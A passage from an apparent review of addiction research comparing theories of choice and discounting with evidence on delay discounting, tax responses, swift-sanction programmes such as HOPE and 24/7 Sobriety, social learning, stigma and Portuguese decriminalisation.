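| Recent evenings spent drinking | Value of drinking tonight | Value of staying sober tonight | Average value per evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Half | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| All | 6 | 0 | 6 |

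Drinking is better tonight in every row, so she always drinks if she judges locally. But she gets 6 an evening if she always drinks and 9 if she never does, so she never drinks if she judges globally. The difference is smaller in one of Heyman's own examples, where someone chooses the drug about 80% of the time under local judgement and about 18% under global judgement. The gap nearly disappears when the alternative becomes more valuable with use and the drug doesn't undermine it. This could be one reason someone drinks less after taking up an absorbing hobby.

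Heyman's curves are illustrations and are not based on data from drug users. Like Ainslie, he makes it true by definition that people choose the better option, so the theory needs independent evidence of how someone is framing the choice. The Cape Town experiment provides some, because the researchers changed the framing themselves and smokers chose differently.

### What the theories predict

Ainslie and Heyman are less specific than the economists about prices, so some of the entries below are inferences from their theories.

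| Theory | Announced price rise | Sudden quitting | Regret | Advance commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie | Use may fall early if the person bundles future choices | Likely, because "never" is a clearer rule than "less" | Yes, after a lapse | Useful when personal rules fail |
| Becker and Murphy | Use falls before the price rises | Yes, for strong addictions | Unhappiness, but no regret at following the plan | No reason for it |
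| Gruber and Köszegi | Use falls before the price rises | Gradual decline in the version they solve | Yes | Wanted by sophisticated users |
| Heyman | No early fall under local judgement | Yes, on switching to global judgement | Yes, on judging the whole pattern | Useful while judging globally |

Researchers have tested the prediction about announced prices more directly than the others. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found in 1994 that US cigarette sales were lower when prices were going to rise the following year. Gruber and Köszegi point out that smokers could seldom have known a rise was coming, because only eight of the 160 state tax increases between 1973 and 1996 became law a year or more before taking effect. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend in smoking, the result reversed.

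Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between a cigarette tax increase becoming law and taking effect. Sales rose in these months because people stocked up. In California, where a 25-cent increase was due in January 1989, monthly sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6. To measure smoking itself, the researchers used birth records from 1989 to 1996, which listed how much mothers smoked. Mothers smoked less once an increase had become law, even though cigarettes still cost the same.

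This is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead, and it counts against purely local judgement. It is less clear how far the result applies to other smokers, because women who have just been pregnant have unusual reasons to cut down. Some may also have under-reported their smoking, although Gruber and Köszegi found no surge in anti-smoking advertising in Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax increases.

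The result doesn't favour Becker and Murphy's model over the present-biased version, since both predict it. Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise to tell the two apart, and Piccoli and Tiezzi note that the standard equation for rational addiction can't separate short-run from long-run discounting. *Addiction and Alcohol Taxation* finds that Japanese drinkers are also forward-looking, but this doesn't distinguish the two models either.

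Commitment is a better way to distinguish them. A planner who never changes her mind might buy something that makes quitting easier, such as nicotine gum, but shouldn't pay to make smoking worse. Yet smokers bet with friends that they will quit, and in one study smokers tore up a dollar bill for each cigarette beyond their daily limit. Participants in a quitting study may do this because the researchers ask them to, but people also make bets on their own. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that commercial commitment devices would solve the problem, because if one company sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could sell a drug to relieve the pain.

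Smokers' failed plans to quit also seem to support present bias. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked over a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were still smoking then, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. More than half of serious attempts to quit fail within a week. Becker and Murphy can reply that quitting is hard and smokers are still looking for a method that works. That could explain some failures, but the average smoker tries to quit every eight and a half months, so such slow learning would be surprising.

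Sudden quitting is less informative, because most of the theories allow for it. To test Becker and Murphy's specific claim, researchers would need to measure how strongly people were addicted and check whether the most addicted were the least likely to taper off.

### Does rational addiction fit almost any data?

The economist Ole Røgeberg ridicules the theory's assumption that people use more and more heroin because they have planned their future consumption and found this to be the best path. His more serious objection, in the same letter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2009), is that economists defend the theory with convenient stories that no evidence could refute.

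Becker and Murphy adapt the model to several awkward facts. They attribute users' unhappiness to stressful events and failed attempts to quit to uncertainty, and they explain binges by adding a second stock that builds up at a different speed. In their account of overeating, appetite builds up quickly and makes people eat more, while weight builds up slowly and eventually makes them eat less, so their eating goes in cycles. The model also allows any degree of impatience, so even someone who completely ignores the future can count as rational.

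A related problem is that the standard statistical test for rational addiction can give false positives. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the test to other goods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. Simulations showed that false positives are likely when consumption changes slowly from year to year, or when demand causes even a little of the variation in price. A positive result is therefore poor evidence that anyone is planning an addiction.

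Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that the fault may lie with the old test, since economists have developed a simpler equation that classifies milk as merely habitual while still finding that cigarette smokers look ahead. They can also point out that the theory makes predictions that could have failed. If smokers ignored the future, they shouldn't have cut down before a tax took effect. Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Other influences on smoking also changed, but the fall is hard to explain if most smokers gave no weight to distant harm. The theory doesn't need everyone to be equally far-sighted. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved more short-sightedly.

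The theory has made successful predictions, but it shares most of them with theories in which people change their minds. This matters more for policy than for forecasting cigarette sales, because smokers who look ahead may still smoke more than they would have chosen in advance. Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, explains that if people become addicted by gradually carrying out a rational plan, addiction needs no more attention from government than any other purchase. That conclusion requires people to have such a plan, and Røgeberg and Melberg (2011), in *Acceptance of unsupported claims about reality*, judge the evidence for such claims about causes and welfare to be poor.

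## Does steep discounting lead to drug use?

In most of the theories above, people who discount the future steeply are more likely to get into trouble with drugs. If steep discounting is a cause, drug users should have a higher *k* than other people, and should have had it before they started. Anything that lowers *k* should also reduce their drug use. Researchers have tested these predictions mostly by asking about money. Drug users do have a higher *k* on average, but whether steep discounting leads them to use drugs is much less clear.

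### Measuring *k*

A widely used questionnaire offers people 27 choices between money now and more money later. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (Felton, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $15 today or $35 in 13 days. By Mazur's formula, these are worth the same to someone with a *k* of 0.103 per day. Anyone who takes the $15 has a higher *k*, and anyone who waits has a lower one. Other questions have different break-even values of *k*, so the answers together narrow a person's *k* to a range.

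Some tasks instead adjust the immediate amount until the person finds it about as attractive as the delayed one. Someone who is equally happy with $500 now or $1,000 in a year has a *k* of 1/365, or about 0.003. The money is usually hypothetical, but *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention* (2015) notes that people seem to answer similarly when they can actually receive some of it.

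### How different are drug users?

*Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) combined 64 comparisons of discounting between people with and without an addictive behaviour. It measured each difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Across all 64 comparisons, *d* was only 0.15, but it rose to 0.58 without the seven from large surveys that asked one to three questions about money. Adjusting for small studies that researchers may have left unpublished lowered it to 0.43.

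MacKillop and colleagues had a good reason to drop the surveys, since one question can't measure *k* precisely. But the surveys also mostly compared ordinary smokers or daily drinkers with everyone else, so the real differences between those groups were probably smaller too. The surveys' size also affected the overall result. One had over 42,000 people, and a method that gave the largest studies less weight put the overall *d* at 0.49.

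The differences were larger in studies of people with a diagnosable problem (0.61) than in studies of milder cases (0.45). The table shows the results for diagnosable problems.

| Problem | Comparisons | *d* | Adjusted *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 6 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gambling | 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Opioids | 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Tobacco | 11 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Several drugs | 9 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
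| Alcohol | 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Cannabis | 1 | 0.20 | – |

The differences between rows were not statistically significant, so the ranking may be due to chance. The *k* values of addicted people and controls also overlap a lot. If we picked one person at random from each group, the addicted person would have the higher *k* about 66% of the time with a *d* of 0.58 and about 62% of the time with a *d* of 0.43, compared with 50% by chance.

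In 2017 Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues combined studies that correlated *k* with the severity of people's addiction or the amount they used. The average correlation was 0.14, so *k* accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for severity than for the amount or frequency of use. This looks much weaker than the 2011 result, partly because the 2011 result came from comparing patients with people who have no problem, which leaves out everyone in between.

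### Newer and smaller studies

Recent comparisons are less consistent. In *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* (2026), Nkrumah, Wetzel and colleagues gave the 27 questions to people in Germany. The mean *k* was 0.084 in people dependent on opioids, 0.061 in those dependent on nicotine, 0.052 in those dependent on cannabis and 0.045 in controls. At the opioid group's mean, $100 due in 30 days is worth 100 / (1 + 0.084 × 30), or about $28 today, compared with about $43 at the controls' mean.

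These dollar amounts can mislead because a few people with very high rates pull the means up. Suppose one person has a *k* of 0.01 and another has a *k* of 0.16. The delayed $100 is worth $77 to the first and $17 to the second, an average of $47, but their mean *k* of 0.085 gives only $28. Nkrumah and colleagues therefore compared the logarithms of *k*, which reduces the influence of extreme values. By that measure, a typical person in the opioid group had a *k* about 2.9 times that of a typical control, whereas the ratio of the raw means is 1.9.

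Only the opioid group differed reliably from the controls. It had just 16 people, all taking prescribed opioids as treatment, and most had previously had a problem with another drug as well, so the result is weak evidence about opioids in particular. The nicotine group had only 23 people, so the study could have missed a difference of the size MacKillop and colleagues found for tobacco. Among the cannabis users, *k* correlated at 0.69 with the number of joints they smoked per day. This is so far above the usual 0.14 that the finding needs to be repeated in a larger group.

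Leenaerts, Ceccarini and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of stress on delay discounting in female patients*, found no difference in how steeply 27 women with alcohol use disorder and 50 healthy women discounted money. The patients also didn't discount alcohol more steeply than the 25 healthy women who answered questions about it. The researchers then stressed the women with arithmetic problems that the computer kept too hard for them and with criticism of their scores. Afterwards, the patients discounted alcohol more steeply than before, but the healthy women didn't.

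The groups were small, and nobody asked about money again after the stress, so the patients may have become more impatient about everything. But if the result holds up, measuring *k* once in a calm laboratory could miss how steeply people discount when they are most likely to drink.

The link may also differ between drugs. In *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* (2024), 97 people answered repeated surveys during their daily lives. Those with a higher *k* reported using tobacco more often, but there was no such link for alcohol or cannabis.

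### Do drug users discount losses?

Most of these studies measured how steeply people discount gains, but the teacher who opens a bottle despite her coming inspection is discounting a cost. To explain why harm doesn't deter drug users, we would want to know whether they discount losses unusually steeply.

Zhang and colleagues compared women with opioid use disorder to students. The women had lower discount rates for losses, but their rates for gains did not differ reliably from the students'. Neither result is strong. The women were about five years older on average and had less education. The students received cash after whatever delay they had chosen, but the treatment centre didn't allow cash, so the women received household goods within a week. The statistical tests also seem to have treated thousands of separate choices as if each came from a different person, which makes any difference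 look more certain than it is. Even so, the difference for gains wasn't significant.

In *Delay discounting of rewards and losses, alcohol use*, Pinger, Skirke and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with 341 people in the UK who drank at least 10 units of alcohol a week. People who discounted gains more steeply had slightly more drinking problems, with a correlation of 0.15. The correlation for losses was 0.09, which was not significant. Nearly 30% of participants almost always chose a smaller, sooner loss over a larger, later one, whereas only 3% were as consistent in waiting for larger gains. Pinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people with alcohol use disorder discounted losses more steeply than others, and one in which they didn't.

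Even if drug users discount losses much as other people do, steep discounting of gains could still contribute to drug use. Giving up a drug brings delayed gains, such as more money and better sleep, and a steep discounter would undervalue them.

Some people may also fail to avoid a harmful consequence because they haven't learned to expect it. Haynes, Kvam and Olino (2026), in *Associations Between Steep Delay Discounting and Punishment Learning*, asked 299 parents to choose between money now and money later, then gave them a card game. On each of 120 turns, the player saw one of four decks and could play a card or pass. Players lost an average of $25 a card on two decks and gained $20 or $25 on the other two, but they had to discover this for themselves.

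The researchers fitted a learning rule like the one for prediction errors, with separate learning rates for gains and losses. At the average rate for losses, 0.09, a player who expected nothing from a deck and then lost $100 would expect to lose $9 next time. People who discounted more steeply had lower learning rates for losses (a correlation of −0.40), and they won less money. Discounting had no clear link with the learning rate for gains, although the model estimated that rate less reliably.

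The losses in the game came immediately, so delay can't explain why steep discounters learned less from them. Perhaps some people who seem to ignore future harm have learned too little from past harm, like the rats that took more shocks after researchers activated their dopamine neurons during punishment. But Haynes and colleagues didn't select the parents for drug use, and the money was hypothetical. The idea still needs testing in people with an addiction.

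### Which comes first?

The group differences could arise because steep discounting leads to drug use, because drug use makes people discount more steeply, or because something else causes both. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) reviews studies that followed young people over time, in which steeper discounting often came before drug use and predicted faster increases in it. There is less evidence that drugs cause a lasting rise in discounting. Most of the effects researchers have found were temporary and came from intoxication, withdrawal or stress.

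*Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* (2020) also found that people who discounted more steeply tended to have more symptoms of substance use disorder a year later. The effect was small but very unlikely to be zero.

Steep discounting also occurs in gambling disorder, for which Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021), in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, found a *d* of 0.82, at least as large as for most drugs. Gambling doesn't involve taking a drug, so steep discounting apparently doesn't require a drug's effect on the brain, although some gamblers also have drug problems.

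Animal experiments could be especially useful because researchers can measure discounting first and then randomly choose which animals get a drug. Haynes and colleagues cite animal research that fits the view that steep discounting comes before drug use. But heavy drug use could also cause steep discounting, a view they attribute to other researchers.

Studying children of parents with drug problems can show whether steep discounting appears before a long history of drug use. Felton and colleagues combined four studies and found that these children discounted more steeply than others, with a *d* of 0.32 and a plausible range of 0.18 to 0.46. In one group that researchers followed for three years, the gap did not change significantly. The gap was no longer significant among children who used no drugs during those years. The children's own drug use might explain part of the gap, or there may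 have been too few non-users to detect it.

Even a clear gap wouldn't show that discounting causes drug use, because these children also share their parents' genes. Some genes might make people both more impatient and more attracted to drugs. Steep discounting would then run in families and appear before drug use, even if reducing it had no effect on drug use. Felton and colleagues point out that the studies they reviewed can't rule this out. A better test would compare identical twins to see whether the one who discounts more steeply is more likely to develop a drug problem.

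### Poverty, education and age

Someone whose rent is due tomorrow has a good reason to take $15 today over $35 in 13 days. This person would get a high *k* on the questionnaire, even if they care about the future as much as anyone. The same goes for someone who has learned not to trust promises of later payment. Poverty could therefore raise *k* and separately increase the risk of drug problems.

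Poverty may make people discount more steeply. Felton and colleagues found that children from poorer families discounted slightly more steeply, with a correlation of −0.10 between income and discounting. Harsh parenting and a chaotic home were often more strongly linked to discounting than income was. Pinger and colleagues cite experiments in which adults discounted more steeply when they imagined losing income. They also cite an international study in which people with low incomes discounted more steeply, but steep discounting didn't predict who would escape poverty. That suggests that poverty affects discounting more than discounting affects poverty.

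In Pinger and colleagues' own results, by contrast, the drinkers' incomes had no significant link with *k*, but those with less education discounted more steeply. After the researchers adjusted for income and education, *k* still accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in drinking problems. When they adjusted for education and age instead, this fell to 0.7% and was no longer significant.

The analysis that adjusted for age was not planned in advance, and it may have removed part of a real effect. If people drink less as they grow older because they become more patient, adjusting for age hides some of the effect of patience. Either way, the effect of *k* in these drinkers was very small.

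### Does lowering *k* reduce drug use?

The most direct test of causation is to change how steeply people discount and see whether their drug use falls. A common method is to have people vividly imagine events in their own future. They might describe a holiday they expect to take in a month and then see a reminder of it while choosing between money now and money in a month.

This approach seems sensible for people who rarely think far ahead. Chen and colleagues describe an early study in which people listed ten future events and said when each would happen. Healthy people looked ahead about five years on average, and people addicted to heroin about nine days.

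Chen and colleagues list 21 tests of the method in people who used tobacco, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine. Eighteen tests measured discounting along with either actual use or demand for the drug. Researchers often assess demand by asking how much people would buy at various prices.

| | Use or demand fell | Use or demand did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting fell | 12 | 2 |
| Discounting did not fall | 3 | 1 |

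Imagining the future usually reduced both discounting and drug use or demand. Use or demand fell in 12 of the 14 tests where discounting fell, and in a similar proportion, 3 of 4, where it didn't. Four tests are too few to establish much, and a small study can miss a real change in *k*. Still, these results give little reason to think that imagining the future works by lowering *k*.

What people imagined also affected demand and discounting differently. Imagining health goals or the harm a drug could do reduced demand for that drug more than imagining general events did. It didn't reduce discounting more, and in one study discounting increased. Thinking about the drug's harm may have made people want it less without making them more patient about money.

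Most of these studies were short and took place in laboratories, and participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. One of the more convincing studies followed 52 people with alcohol use disorder at home. They received text messages twice a day reminding them to imagine events in their future, and gave daily breath samples for 14 days. They drank less than before. Chen and colleagues note that few studies have formally tested whether a change in discounting explains a change in use. Doing so would require measuring *k* several times and checking whether it falls before use does.

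### From money to health, prison and family

How steeply someone discounts money doesn't tell us exactly how steeply they discount anything else. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* (2017) concludes from earlier studies that users discount their own drug more steeply than money. According to *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking* (2014), both smokers and non-smokers discounted food more steeply than money. The paper also argues that someone who is impatient about one thing tends to be impatient about others. If so, a money questionnaire can help identify people who are likely to discount their health more steeply than others do, but it can't measure how steeply they discount it.

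Applying the discount rates for money to distant harm makes the problem obvious. The table uses the raw means from Nkrumah and colleagues, which are only a rough guide.

| Delay | Weight at the controls' mean | Weight at the opioid group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 61% | 46% |
| 30 days | 43% | 28% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 20 years | 0.3% | 0.2% |

At these rates, neither group would give much weight to liver disease 20 years away. The difference between weights of 0.3% and 0.2% can't explain why one person drinks heavily and another doesn't. Yet many people seem to act on distant risks, as the fall in smoking after the 1964 Surgeon General's report suggests. They must either discount their health much less steeply than money or have other reasons for abstaining.

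The difference between the two groups is largest for costs a few weeks away, such as losing a job. If discounting matters for drug use, it probably matters most for these costs. Discounting could also partly explain why payments for drug-free tests work, since they provide part of the benefit of abstaining much sooner.

Prison and the loss of a family differ from delayed money in other ways. A prison sentence may never come, so a drug user who ignores the risk might be discounting a delayed punishment or just expecting not to get caught. A marriage may break down over hundreds of evenings, none of which seems decisive, so there is no single delay to put into the formula. Another difference is that people can borrow money when they run short, but can't borrow time with their children.

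Researchers could ask people about losses such as illness or losing their children, and see whether the answers are better than answers about money at predicting who keeps using drugs. The questions would have to remain hypothetical, because researchers can't ethically make participants ill or take away their children to test their answers.

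## How do social sanctions and learning limit drug use?

Other people can make drug users face some consequences sooner, because they react partly to what the drug use might lead to. The teacher's drinking may not damage her liver for 20 years, but her partner can be annoyed tonight and a colleague can smell wine on her breath tomorrow. If she keeps missing work, she could lose her job within weeks. In a custody dispute, a judge might ask about her drinking before it has visibly harmed her children.

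Legal penalties for drug use are often uncertain and slow. On most nights the police don't arrest a drug user, and a trial can take months. Suppose someone rates the harm of a few days in jail at 10 and of a long prison sentence at 500, and their discount rate *k* is 0.2 per day. A certain jail stay starting tomorrow counts as 10 / (1 + 0.2 × 1), or 8.3. A one-in-ten chance of prison in six months has an expected harm of 50, which counts as only 50 / (1 + 0.2 × 180), or 1.4. If people discount penalties in this way, a small, quick and certain penalty should deter them more than a severe one that is delayed and unlikely.

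### Quick and certain penalties

According to *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* (Satel and Lilienfeld, 2014), military doctors estimated that nearly half of the US Army's enlisted men in Vietnam had tried heroin or opium, and that 10–25% were addicted. In 1971 the army began to require a clean urine test before anyone could fly home. Most users stopped as word spread, and almost all of those who failed the test passed on their second try. Passing only required them to stop for a short time, but many addicted men evidently could do that when they would otherwise have missed their flight home.

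South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme applies a similar idea to drinking. It began in 2005 with people arrested more than once for drink-driving, and judges later ordered other offenders to join. Most participants take a breath test every morning and evening. Anyone who fails or skips a test goes straight to jail, usually for a day or two. The programme works like paying people for drug-free tests, except that participants avoid a loss instead of earning a reward.

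Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (2013), report that over 17,000 people took part in the program in its first six years, and that 99.3% of some 3.7 million scheduled breath tests were clean. The remaining 0.7% still amounts to about 26,000 failed or missed tests, an average of one and a half per participant. The tests also miss a good deal of drinking. A 160-pound man who has five drinks in two hours will probably test at zero eight hours later, so he could drink after the evening test and still pass in the morning.

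Better evidence comes from arrests. Counties adopted the programme at different times, so Kilmer and colleagues could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that didn't. Repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%, though both estimates are imprecise. Road crashes showed no clear fall overall. First-time drink-driving arrests didn't fall either, which suggests that hearing about the programme did little to deter people who weren't in it.

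Kilmer and Midgette (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, followed people arrested for drink-driving for the second or third time. Judges might have picked the most promising offenders for the programme, so the researchers based their estimate on whether it was available in the county of arrest. Taking part lowered the chance of being arrested again or having probation revoked within a year by 13.7 percentage points, or about half. The estimates for two and three years were less certain.

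### HOPE and the trial that didn't repeat its result

Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) extended the approach to illegal drugs. Judge Steven Alm started it in 2004, after noticing that people on probation could fail many drug tests before anything happened, and then go to prison for years. Under HOPE, a judge first warns people on probation that every violation will bring a short jail stay. They phone a hotline each weekday morning to learn whether they must take a drug test that day. Those who fail repeatedly have to enter treatment.

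Hawken and Kleiman (2009) say in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that about two-thirds of participants abused methamphetamine. Even so, just over half of those in the pilot project neither missed nor failed a test in their first year, and only about 15% of the total ended up in compulsory treatment. Judges initially gave jail terms of different lengths, but longer terms reduced drug use no more than shorter ones, which fits the idea that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

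The pilot did not assign people at random, but a trial that began in 2007 did, and 493 people were eligible for it. The US Justice Department then paid for a larger trial, which randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to HOPE or ordinary probation. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) describes this larger trial. The Hawaii figures in the table come from Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE*.

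| Outcome | Hawaii: HOPE | Hawaii: ordinary | Four sites: HOPE | Four sites: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% | 12.5% | 31.2% |
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

The Hawaii trial lasted a year, while the larger, four-site trial tracked arrests for almost two years on average. The Hawaii trial used urine samples to test for drugs, and the four-site trial used saliva samples taken at 12 months.

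The large fall in arrests in Hawaii did not recur elsewhere, and it had shrunk in Hawaii by the 76-month follow-up in *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016). The HOPE group then averaged 0.91 new charges, compared with 1.12 for the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, only 13% of the HOPE group had returned to prison, compared with 27% of the comparison group.

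The larger trial's results were more encouraging for drug use, which is more relevant here, than for arrests. In *Still HOPEful*, Humphreys and Kilmer (2020) criticise the main journal article for leaving out drug use, an outcome that the researchers had registered in advance and that had improved significantly. CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates such programmes, considered the drug tests in a second review but still rates the model "Ineffective", mainly because arrests and convictions didn't fall.

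The drug-test result is promising but uncertain. Only 149 people took the 12-month test. Nobody tested those who were in jail, and HOPE jailed more people, so some of the heaviest users in the HOPE group may be missing. A third of the HOPE group reported or received residential treatment, three times the share in the other group, which may explain some of the difference. Lattimore and colleagues also mention that a similar programme in Delaware reduced neither drug use nor crime in a trial.

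Interviews suggest that quick penalties affect people differently. Most HOPE participants who gave longer interviews said they hadn't thought much about punishment before breaking a rule, though some became more careful with time. Others planned to go back to drugs as soon as probation ended. Some came to rely on the hotline to stay sober, as some smokers rely on bets to quit, and worried about managing without it. Some participants also lost their jobs because they couldn't fit the testing around work. This is a serious drawback, since a job is one of the things that compete with a drug.

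### Doctors with a licence to lose

Most US states have a programme for doctors with drug or alcohol problems. Doctors sign a contract, go through treatment, and then typically take random tests for about five years. Those who keep failing can lose their licence to practise. *Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 904 doctors in 16 of these programmes. Half had mainly misused alcohol, and over a third had mainly misused opioids.

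Of the 647 doctors who finished their contracts or had them extended, 81% never had a positive test, over an average of 94 tests each. This best-known result leaves out the 155 doctors who failed to complete the programme and the 102 who moved out of their state.

| Doctors counted | Number | Stayed in and never tested positive |
|---|---|---|
| Finished or had contract extended | 647 | 81% |
| All with known outcomes | 802 | 65% |
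| All admitted | 904 | 58% |

The last row is too pessimistic, because 78 of the doctors who moved had transferred to another state's programme, generally in good standing. But the sample may make the programmes look better than they are, because McLellan and colleagues could include only those with computerised records, which may have been the best funded or best led.

Geuijen, van den Broek and colleagues (2021), in *Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder*, combined 29 studies and found that 72% of participants stayed abstinent, but none of the studies had a control group. The rate was 79% where monitoring began after treatment. It was lower where monitoring began at the start of treatment, though the paper gives two conflicting figures, 53% and 61%. Much of that gap could be due to selection, because people who drop out of treatment never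 enter studies where monitoring begins afterwards.

Doctors would probably do better than most patients even without monitoring. They have a well-paid job to return to, and most of those in McLellan's study had residential care, for an average of 72 days. The results show that many addicted doctors can abstain for years under these conditions, but not how much the threat to their licences contributes.

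### Rules among drug users

Drug users also set limits for one another. In his 1984 book *Drug, Set, and Setting*, the psychiatrist Norman Zinberg described people who had used heroin or other opioids for years without becoming addicted. They tended to follow rules, such as using only at weekends, never spending the rent money and never using with strangers. They also had rituals for getting and taking the drug, often with the same friends.

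These rules may work like the bundled choices in Ainslie's theory, with friends helping to enforce them. If someone whose rule is to use drugs only on Saturdays takes them on a Tuesday, friends who follow the same rule will notice and may disapprove at once, which makes it harder to treat that Tuesday as an exception.

Zinberg's interviews are good evidence that some people control their heroin use, but weak evidence that rules are the reason. He recruited volunteers and relied largely on what they told him. People who can easily limit their heroin use may also find it easy to follow rules about it, and some controlled users may become addicted later.

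Friends can also teach people to enjoy a drug. In a 1953 paper based on 50 interviews, the sociologist Howard Becker argued that a new cannabis user has to learn how to smoke it so that it has an effect, how to recognise the effect, and how to enjoy it. Beginners often felt nothing, or felt dizzy and frightened, until more experienced users told them what to notice and assured them it was pleasant. Those who never learned to recognise and enjoy the effect stopped using cannabis.

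The same chemical effect can therefore be frightening or pleasant depending on what someone has learned, which complicates the idea that a drug simply triggers a reward. Learning probably matters less for drugs with a fast, strong effect. Nearly all the volunteers whom Manza and colleagues injected with methylphenidate felt high without being taught to. Becker also mostly interviewed people who had gone on using cannabis, so his account may miss those who liked it straight away but stopped for other reasons.

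### Learning from other people's harm

People can learn that a drug is dangerous without taking it. Monitoring the Future, an annual survey of US school students, asks how risky they think various drugs are. In 1978, 35% of final-year students saw great risk in regular cannabis use and about 11% used it daily. By 1991, 79% saw great risk and only about 2% used it daily. Availability doesn't explain the change, because more than 80% said cannabis was easy to get throughout the period.

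Attitudes to cocaine and its use changed more suddenly. The basketball player Len Bias died after taking it in June 1986. The share of final-year students who saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice rose from 34% that year to 48% the next, and use in the past year fell from about 13% to 10%. Students didn't report that cocaine had become harder to get. But Congress passed harsh new drug penalties in autumn 1986, so fear of the law may have contributed.

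Perceived risk and use could also be linked because students who have decided to use a drug persuade themselves that it is safe. The link has not always held, however. Between 2006 and 2019, the share of students who saw great risk in regular cannabis use fell by almost half, to about 30%, but use rose only slightly. Belief in a drug's dangers may deter some people, but most others who avoid the drug may do so for different reasons.

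The fall in smoking is the largest example. About 42% of US adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report, and about 11% did by the early 2020s. Higher taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free laws all contributed, so it is hard to tell from the total how much was due to learning. Differences by education are more informative. The economist Damien de Walque found that smoking fell earlier and further among university graduates than among people with less education. Both groups faced much the same prices and laws, and higher prices should, if anything, have had more effect on people with less money. Graduates probably learned of the danger sooner or took it more seriously, though they may also have had more friends who were quitting.

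The researchers Andrew Golub and Bruce Johnson made a similar comparison between generations for crack, using urine tests from people under arrest. Among young people arrested in Manhattan, the share testing positive for cocaine fell from around 70% in the late 1980s to under a quarter by 1996, while it stayed much higher among older people. Many of the young had grown up watching crack ruin relatives and neighbours, and "crackhead" had become an insult. Price and supply are poor explanations for the fall, since cocaine remained cheap and older users still found it. Harsh sentences are harder to rule out, because they may deter a young person deciding whether to start more than someone already addicted. Changes in whom the police arrested could also have affected the figures.

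### When disapproval becomes stigma

The insult that helped put young people off crack presumably made life worse for those already using it. The teacher can avoid disapproval of tonight's drinking by staying sober, which gives her a reason not to drink. But stigma attaches to the person and can last after the drug use ends. If her colleagues will think of her as a drunk whatever she does, their contempt gives her little reason to stop. It may also leave her without the friends and work that would have helped her stop.

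Shame can still prompt people to quit. Satel and Lilienfeld report that their patients described moments such as "My God, I almost robbed someone!" These people were comparing what they had done with who they wanted to be. That comparison is easier for people who still have a good opinion of themselves to protect. We also hear such stories mainly from people who managed to quit.

Seeking treatment means admitting to a problem, so stigma can deter people from it. In a 2010 analysis of a large US survey, Katherine Keyes and colleagues found that people with an alcohol disorder were less likely to have had treatment if they thought others looked down on people like them. The survey can't show that stigma was the cause, but doctors' behaviour also suggests that it deters people. *The opioid‐impaired provider* traces the US doctors' programmes to a 1973 report in which the American Medical Association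 complained that doctors failed to seek help and that a "conspiracy of silence" surrounded addiction. The programmes therefore promised confidentiality. In McLellan's study, 55% of doctors still entered because a licensing board, hospital or other body formally required it, and families, colleagues or employers had pressed the rest. Geuijen and colleagues note that some European programmes offer free help to people who come forward, and that 45–75% of their participants refer themselves.

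A threat can therefore keep people in treatment while discouraging others from asking for it. Studies of people already in a programme will detect only the first effect, because they leave out those who stayed away.

### What happens when penalties are removed?

In July 2001 Portugal decriminalized possession of small amounts of any drug. Police still confiscate the drug and send the person to a local panel, which can impose a fine or suspend the case if an addicted person enters treatment. In a 2010 evaluation, Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens compared trends in Portugal with those in Spain and Italy. The share of Portuguese adults who had ever used an illegal drug rose from 7.8% in 2001 to 12% in 2007, but use in the past year barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.7%. Lifetime use tends to rise anyway as older people who never tried drugs pass the survey's upper age limit. Estimates of problematic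 use fell slightly, and new HIV diagnoses among drug users fell by more than two-thirds between 2000 and 2008.

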